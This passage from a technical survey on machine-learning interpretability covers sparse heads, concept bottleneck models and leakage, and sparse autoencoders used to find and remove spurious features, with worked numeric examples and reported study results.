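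| Units | Non-zero weights | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum and difference | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

An L1 penalty on the heads' weights favours separate factors over mixtures of them, provided that training fixes the scale of the units. Weight decay does not, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same when the factors are rotated into mixtures.

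*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2023) proves that heads with as few non-zero weights as possible can identify the factors up to order and scale. The proof assumes that the representation is already correct up to a linear map, which the results for class labels provide. The tasks must also use different small sets of factors. For any two factors, each must be used in at least one task that doesn't use the other.

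If the tasks don't meet this condition, sparsity can favour the wrong axes. For example, when one task depends on $c_1+c_2$ and another on $c_1-c_2$, the heads are sparsest if the units represent this sum and difference rather than $c_1$ and $c_2$ separately.

Spurious correlations can cause this failure. Suppose one task is to name the bird from the core cue $c$ and the spurious cue $s$, and another is to name the background. The best head for the bird task uses $2.20\,c+2.94\,s$, while the best head for the background task uses only $s$. The penalty would favor a unit that computes the whole mixture $2.20\,c+2.94\,s$, because the bird task could then use one weight instead of two. Balancing the bird task's data removes the problem, since the best head for that task then uses only $c$.

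### Whether disentangled features help later tasks

Disentangled units are easier to interpret, and researchers also hoped they would make new tasks easier to learn. In theory, whether they do depends on the classifier trained on them. Rotating the features doesn't change the predictions of logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, so rotating them into alignment with the factors can't improve it. Rotation can change the predictions of decision trees, which split on one unit at a time, and of linear models with an L1 penalty.

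The large 2018 experiment gave little support to this hope. For each model, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy of boosted trees trained on 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. A useful code should let the trees learn from fewer examples and so give a higher ratio, but models with better disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios. The later, longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reaches the same conclusion.

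Higher disentanglement scores were correlated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D. However, some of the scores may partly measure how much information the code contains, which would produce the same correlation. Few of the models were well disentangled, which also weakens the negative result. The new tasks were to predict the factors themselves, so the experiment didn't test other benefits of disentanglement.

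The 2020 study of pairs used more reliably disentangled models and more varied tasks. Locatello and colleagues trained over a million classifiers on the models' codes and concluded that the codes were useful for predicting under a shift in the data, for making fairer predictions and for abstract visual reasoning. Träuble and colleagues also found that training on pairs improved fairness. When one of two correlated factors stood for a sensitive attribute such as sex, predictions of the other factor from ordinary VAE codes became less fair as the correlation grew, and training on pairs greatly reduced this unfairness. Lachapelle and colleagues report that disentangled features generalise better when the new heads are sparse, which fits the argument about rotation.

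A network can sometimes handle new combinations of factors without disentangling them. Träuble and colleagues examined a model that mixed object size and viewing angle in two units. The model could still reconstruct scenes with combinations that had no chance of appearing in training, and the codes for these scenes extended the regular grid formed by the codes for familiar combinations. A linear map from the two units could therefore remain accurate on the new combinations, even though neither unit could be interpreted alone.

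Most of this evidence comes from small rendered images with a few known factors, and Träuble and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to high-resolution images. Chew and Wang say disentangled training is especially hard under spurious correlations, partly because correlated factors are difficult to separate.

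## Getting readable dimensions out of a trained network

Disentangled training has worked mainly on small rendered images, so researchers have also looked for ways to make ordinary trained networks easier to read. Refitting the head so that each class depends on only a few units takes the least compute. A concept bottleneck makes the network predict named properties first, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then predict the label from those. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the network unchanged and rewrites its activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

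### A head that uses few units

The head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 has about two million weights, far too many for a person to check. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the network frozen and fitted a sparser head with the elastic net penalty:

$$\lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\right]$$

Penalizing the sum of absolute weights sets many weights to zero. Adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights spreads weight across units that are near-copies of each other. Suppose two identical units need a total weight of 1. The absolute weights add up to 1 whether the head uses one unit or splits the weight between them, but an even split halves the sum of squares compared with using one unit. The head therefore keeps both copies, which gives a person more units to read but makes the choice of units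 less arbitrary.

Wong and colleagues fitted heads over a range of $\lambda$ values and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, about 20 units per class were enough for an accurate head. They then tested how much of each head's accuracy came from its most heavily weighted units, using ten per class for ImageNet and five for a BERT network that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive.

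| Task and head | All units | Heaviest units only | All other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary head | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse head | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, ordinary head | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse head | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

On the film reviews, the five units with the largest weights in the ordinary head did little better than guessing, and removing them didn't reduce the head's accuracy. Someone who inspected only those five would learn almost nothing about how the network decides. The search by Singla and Feizi may have the same problem, because they inspected five units per class in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary head. For a network of that kind, Wong and colleagues got 29.0% accuracy from the ten units with the largest weights and 61.2% from all the units. Singla and Feizi ranked units by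 average contribution instead of weight, which may have given a better selection.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a sparse head helps people predict the network's behavior. Crowd workers saw pictures of what five of a class's units respond to, along with the units' weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse head and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

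Both heads use the same units, so the improvement came from choosing fewer and better ones, and the units were as mixed as before. The head that Le and colleagues fitted to skin lesions kept only about 80 units, and some of those with the largest weights still responded to both the lesion and the patch. Sparsity can even interfere with cancelling a spurious cue. If $h_1=c+0.3\,s$ and $h_2=s$, a head needs weights of 1 and −0.3 to recover $c$. A penalty that drops the smaller weight makes the head easier to interpret but leaves $s$ in the score.

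Sparse heads are more useful for noticing such cues. Wong and colleagues applied one to a BERT network that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment. Such words made up 43% of the words that best characterised the units for "not toxic", which suggested that the network now treated them as signs that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of three toxic comments lowered their toxicity scores by 0.03 to 0.06 and changed each verdict to "not toxic". The original scores were 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, so these examples are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

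### Predicting named concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make one layer of a network as wide as a list of concepts and train each of its units to predict one concept. The rest of the network sees only those units:

$$x\ \longrightarrow\ \hat c=g(x)\ \longrightarrow\ \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The training images need labels for every concept, but new images don't. Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One has 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis, in which radiologists graded each X-ray for severity and for ten signs such as bone spurs. The other is CUB, the bird dataset behind Waterbirds, with 200 species and 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

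- **Independent.** Train $g$ to predict the concepts, and train $f$ on the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** Train $g$ first, then train $f$ on its predictions.
- **Joint.** Train both together on the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

The table gives errors, so lower is better. The X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors. The standard network's concept errors come from linear probes.

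| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays and between 2.4 and 6.8 points on the birds.

A person can correct a concept bottleneck model by changing the concepts it predicts. Suppose the model scores "waterbird" as 3 × (webbed feet) + 2 × (flat bill) − 2.5. A duck is standing in tall grass, so the model predicts a flat bill but no webbed feet. The score is −0.5, and the model classifies the duck as a landbird. If a person can see the feet and changes that concept from 0 to 1, the score rises to 2.5. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

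The correction works because the label depends on the image only through the concepts. A network trained to predict species and concepts side by side had the lowest species error of all, 16.2%, but changing one of its predicted concepts does not change the predicted species.

Correcting a concept changes a number inside the network, so it can improve the prediction even when the concept doesn't cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling is a symptom of the disease, but replacing a wrong value for it with the right one can still improve the predicted grade.

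Good concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that a unit responds to its concept. Koh and colleagues cleaned the noisy bird attributes by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets that label. A network could therefore get the wing colour right by recognising a crow from its head, or by using the background. Koh and colleagues warn that spurious correlations can produce high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

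A bottleneck gives only partial protection against spurious features. If 95% of the training images with webbed feet also show water, the unit for webbed feet can learn to respond to water. A bottleneck protects better when many classes share a concept and appear against different backgrounds, because no single background then predicts the concept. Koh and colleagues tested the effect of changing backgrounds with TravelingBirds, which places birds from CUB in new scenes, and reported that bottlenecks can be more robust than standard networks.

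### Leakage

A concept unit can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Let $c$ be +1 for webbed feet and −1 otherwise, let $s$ be +1 for water and −1 for land, and suppose the unit for webbed feet has the value

$$\hat c=3c+s$$

Its four possible values are 4, 2, −2 and −4. The sign is always correct for the feet, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the size also carries information about the background, which an $f$ with a hidden layer, like the one Koh and colleagues used for X-rays, can learn to use. Correcting the unit by hand would then also overwrite the information about the background.

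One test for leakage is to remove concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) argues that, for the same two datasets, a single concept may predict the label poorly, so removing concepts should sharply reduce accuracy.

One yes-or-no concept can separate the birds into at most two sets, so with 200 equally common species, a bottleneck that passes on only that answer can't exceed 1% accuracy. Seven such concepts give at most 128 combinations, which limits accuracy to 64%. A network that beats these limits must be using more than the yes-or-no answers.

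Joint training encourages leakage the most, because the label loss also shapes the concept units. On the bird data, it lowered the species error by about four points compared with independent training. Leakage may explain part of that gain, but the concept errors don't show whether it does, because joint training had the lowest concept error too.

Rounding each concept to yes or no before it reaches $f$ removes most leakage. In the example above, rounding turns 4 and 2 into the same answer. Some leakage can remain in the pattern of mistakes, for instance if the network misses webbed feet only on land.

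### Adding concepts to a network that is already trained

A post-hoc bottleneck doesn't require retraining the features. The simplest version fits a linear probe for each concept to the frozen top layer, then fits a new head to the probes' outputs. But a network may not encode the concepts well if it wasn't trained to. In the table above, probes on the standard network got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, nearly three times as many as the bottlenecks did.

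*Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* emphasises editing the head, which changes the network's behaviour on every image, whereas correcting a concept by hand fixes the prediction for only one. If the head gives weight to a concept such as "water in the background", a user can set that weight to zero. This removes the background's influence only if the other concept scores don't also contain information about it, so the probes for those concepts need balanced data.

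Labelling concepts is expensive, so later work has tried to avoid it. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several methods that use language models to propose concepts and refine them for a task. A person or a model must still name the concepts in advance, so a bottleneck won't reveal a cue that isn't among them.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns its directions from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each direction is present, and a decoder, which adds the directions up again. For a layer with activations $h$, the version that Templeton and colleagues used is

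$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=b_0+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i\,d_i$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for direction $i$, $d_i$ is the decoder's direction, and $b_i$ and $b_0$ are constants. Papers call each direction, together with its activation $f_i$, a feature. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most activations at zero. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the SAE from avoiding the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Another common version has no penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

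The number of directions $F$ is usually larger than the number of units, because a layer in superposition represents more features than it has units. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by using a short code, but an SAE can use a long one because only a few of its entries are active at a time.

For a small example, take a layer with two units and an SAE with three directions:

| SAE feature | Direction |
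|---|---|
| Duck's bill | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Ripples | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Grass | (−1, 0) |

Suppose the encoder uses the same vectors and all constants are zero. A bill of strength 5 gives the activations $h=(3,4)$. The encoder computes 5 for the bill, −1.4 for ripples and −3 for grass, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches $h$ exactly. Ripples of strength 5 would give $h=(3,-4)$. The first unit is 3 in both cases, so its value can't be used to distinguish a bill from ripples, but the SAE features can.

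The penalty favours these directions over the original units. Describing (3, 4) with the two unit axes takes activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$, while the penalty for using the bill direction alone is $5\lambda$. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss for the bill is lowest at an activation of 4.9 instead of 5. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call this feature shrinkage in *Aligned Training*.

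The same penalty causes trouble when features often occur together. If a picture shows both the bill and the ripples at strength 5, then $h=(6,0)$. The penalty is $10\lambda$ if the SAE uses the two correct directions, but only $6\lambda$ if it uses the single direction $(1,0)$. When most ducks are on water, the SAE can therefore lower its loss by learning a feature for "duck on water", which combines two things that someone looking for spurious features wants to separate.

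Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead features, which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest SAE and 65% of the largest. The largest therefore had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

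### How the aim differs from disentangled training

A β-VAE is meant to learn a short code with one unit for each factor that generated the images. Mueller and colleagues point out that such methods learn a representation from scratch, while interpretability researchers try to simplify a network that is already trained. An SAE succeeds if it describes what the network represents, including spurious cues. It cannot recover a factor, such as coat colour, that the network has discarded.

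An SAE also relies on sparsity instead of independence, and it may use many features for one concept. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, a probe for a single concept generally needed about ten SAE features before its accuracy levelled off.

In both approaches, unlabelled data may not determine the directions, and ordinary SAEs are not guaranteed to find the true ones. Mueller and colleagues also tested an SAE variant that learns from the differences between pairs of inputs and has such a guarantee, much like the methods that train a VAE on pairs of images. It was among the best of the SAEs at recovering known concepts.

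### Removing a spurious feature

Once an SAE has a separate feature for a spurious cue, removing it means subtracting $f_i\,d_i$ from the activations. In the top layer, the consequences are easy to calculate because the head is linear. The class scores change by exactly

$$-f_i\,W d_i$$

so $W d_i$ shows in advance which classes the removal would affect. In earlier layers, the change passes through nonlinear computations and has to be measured.

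In SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the SAE features that a classifier uses and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task. This can correct a classifier even when no balanced data exist.

SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes an automatic version called Spurious Correlation Removal. In Brzozowski and Chung's example, a classifier learns to predict a person's profession from the SAE features of a text, using data where profession is correlated with gender. The test then sets the features that encode gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

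Suppose profession is the core cue and gender the spurious one in the two-cue example. If the SAE has a separate feature for each, setting the gender feature to zero has the same effect as removing the spurious cue from the input, which raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90%. If the SAE has one feature for "female nurse", removing it also removes evidence about the profession.

Brzozowski and Chung used the test to evaluate a change to SAE training that forces each feature's encoder vector and decoder direction to have an inner product of 1. The change nearly eliminated dead features. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, it improved the removal scores at every level of sparsity. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active, and the new method was better above that.

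The test requires identifying the gender features, usually with labels. Someone with gender labels for a few hundred examples can also refit the head on balanced data, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE is the best tool.

### Removing the background from CLIP

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, removed background directions from CLIP without using an SAE or any images. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. It can classify a picture without training on the task, by comparing the picture's features with those of a phrase for each class.

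CLIP's image network is a transformer, whose attention heads copy information between parts of the picture. These heads are unrelated to the classifier's head. A matrix in each attention head determines what the head copies. Gentile and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split each matrix into directions, then described each direction with a few phrases. One direction, for example, matched "ocean beach" and "surf culture". They analysed 64 directions in each of the 16 attention heads in each of the last four layers, 4,096 in all. For Waterbirds, they set the strength of the background directions to zero.

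| Network | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole background attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.7 points to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it slightly. This is good evidence that the chosen directions encoded the background and that CLIP used them. The result is still far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by refitting the head of a ResNet-50 on balanced data. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing directions is mainly worth trying when labelled images are unavailable.

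### Side effects of steering

Steering means changing an SAE feature's activation to alter what the network does. Mueller and colleagues found that steering often affects unrelated concepts, even though their SAEs had scored well on DCI's measure of disentanglement. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). For each concept value, they raised the activation of the most correlated feature and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept.

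Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The average score across features ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the language model. Because the sum covers seven to nine values, these scores correspond to a typical side effect on each value of roughly 15% to 50% of the intended effect.

Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects, but overlapping directions might. In the duck example, the bill and ripples directions have an inner product of −0.28, so adding 5 to the bill feature lowers the reading along the ripples direction by 1.4, even though each feature responds to only one thing.

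Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, which may push the network far outside its normal range. Removing a feature is a milder change and could have smaller side effects.

### Whether another seed gives the same feature

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds often learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this matters for editing. The experiment paired each feature of one SAE with the feature of another whose direction was most similar, while allowing each feature only one partner. Li removed the first feature, separately removed its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

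$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images. A removal carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which allows an angle of up to 29 degrees between two changes of equal size.

Li ran the test on two 12-layer vision transformers: DINOv2, which learns without labels, and SigLIP, which learns from captioned images. The first row below shows the setting Li used to develop the test, and each of the other rows changes one thing about that setting.

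| Network and layer | SAE features | Matched pairs that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 of 2,560 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) |

When Li shuffled the partners, no removal carried over, so even 12% is far above chance. But a user wants a feature that would reappear with any seed, and in the last three settings only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled features carried over to all four other SAEs.

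Similar directions aren't enough, because two features can add the same direction in different parts of the image. Suppose two features have identical directions and equally large activations overall, but the cosine between their activations is only 0.5. Comparing what they add to the layer then gives an error of 1, the same as if the second SAE had removed nothing.

One SAE may also split a feature into several that the other keeps together. Li checked this by replacing each feature's partner with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. Among the pairs whose encoder or decoder vectors matched poorly, this produced a good match for at most 11 in any of the three main settings, so splitting explains few of the failures.

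These SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might make features more stable. Brzozowski and Chung's constraint also made SAEs from different seeds more alike, although they compared only the features' directions. For now, a sensible precaution is to train a second SAE and check that removing the matching feature has the same effect.

### Comparison with linear probes

If someone can already name a concept, a linear probe usually detects it better than an SAE does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers fitted to SAE features did no better than classifiers fitted directly to the language model's activations. This also held when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, conditions in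 which a sparse description might have helped. In a second comparison, by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, logistic regression on the activations beat the SAE.

Peng and colleagues' explanation is that SAE features contain less information than the activations, because they are computed from the activations and reconstruct them imperfectly. They also report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority in response to this research. Mueller and colleagues found the same advantage for probes in their own data, except when the concepts were almost perfectly correlated.

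### Finding features that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds. They argue that the negative results all concern tasks in which someone specifies the concept first, whereas an SAE can list concepts that nobody specified. One of their examples is finding which properties of a news headline predict how many readers engage with it. A probe can only test properties that someone has already suggested.

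The usual procedure is to train an SAE on the texts' representations, find the features that predict the outcome, and ask a language model what the texts that most activate each feature have in common. Researchers can check the description by using it to label new texts and comparing the labels with the feature's activations. Peng and colleagues suggest using the same approach to find unknown spurious correlations in existing classifiers.

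Such a search will turn up some features by chance. With 32,768 features and a 5% threshold for significance, about 1,600 would seem to predict the label even if none did. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this by giving each feature an artificial counterpart with the same correlations to the other features but no link to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its counterpart. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, 129 of 512 very active features in a small language model passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, since a feature for past tense could be real and still fail a test about sentiment. Because the test measures prediction, a spurious feature that predicts the label passes as easily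 as a core one.

An SAE is therefore most useful in checking a classifier for finding candidate cues to test. If a feature seems to respond to hospital markers on X-rays, the next step is to collect images with and without the markers and compare the classifier's accuracy within each diagnosis. If the classifier relies on the markers, refitting the head on the same labelled images gives a repair that doesn't depend on the SAE having isolated the cue correctly.
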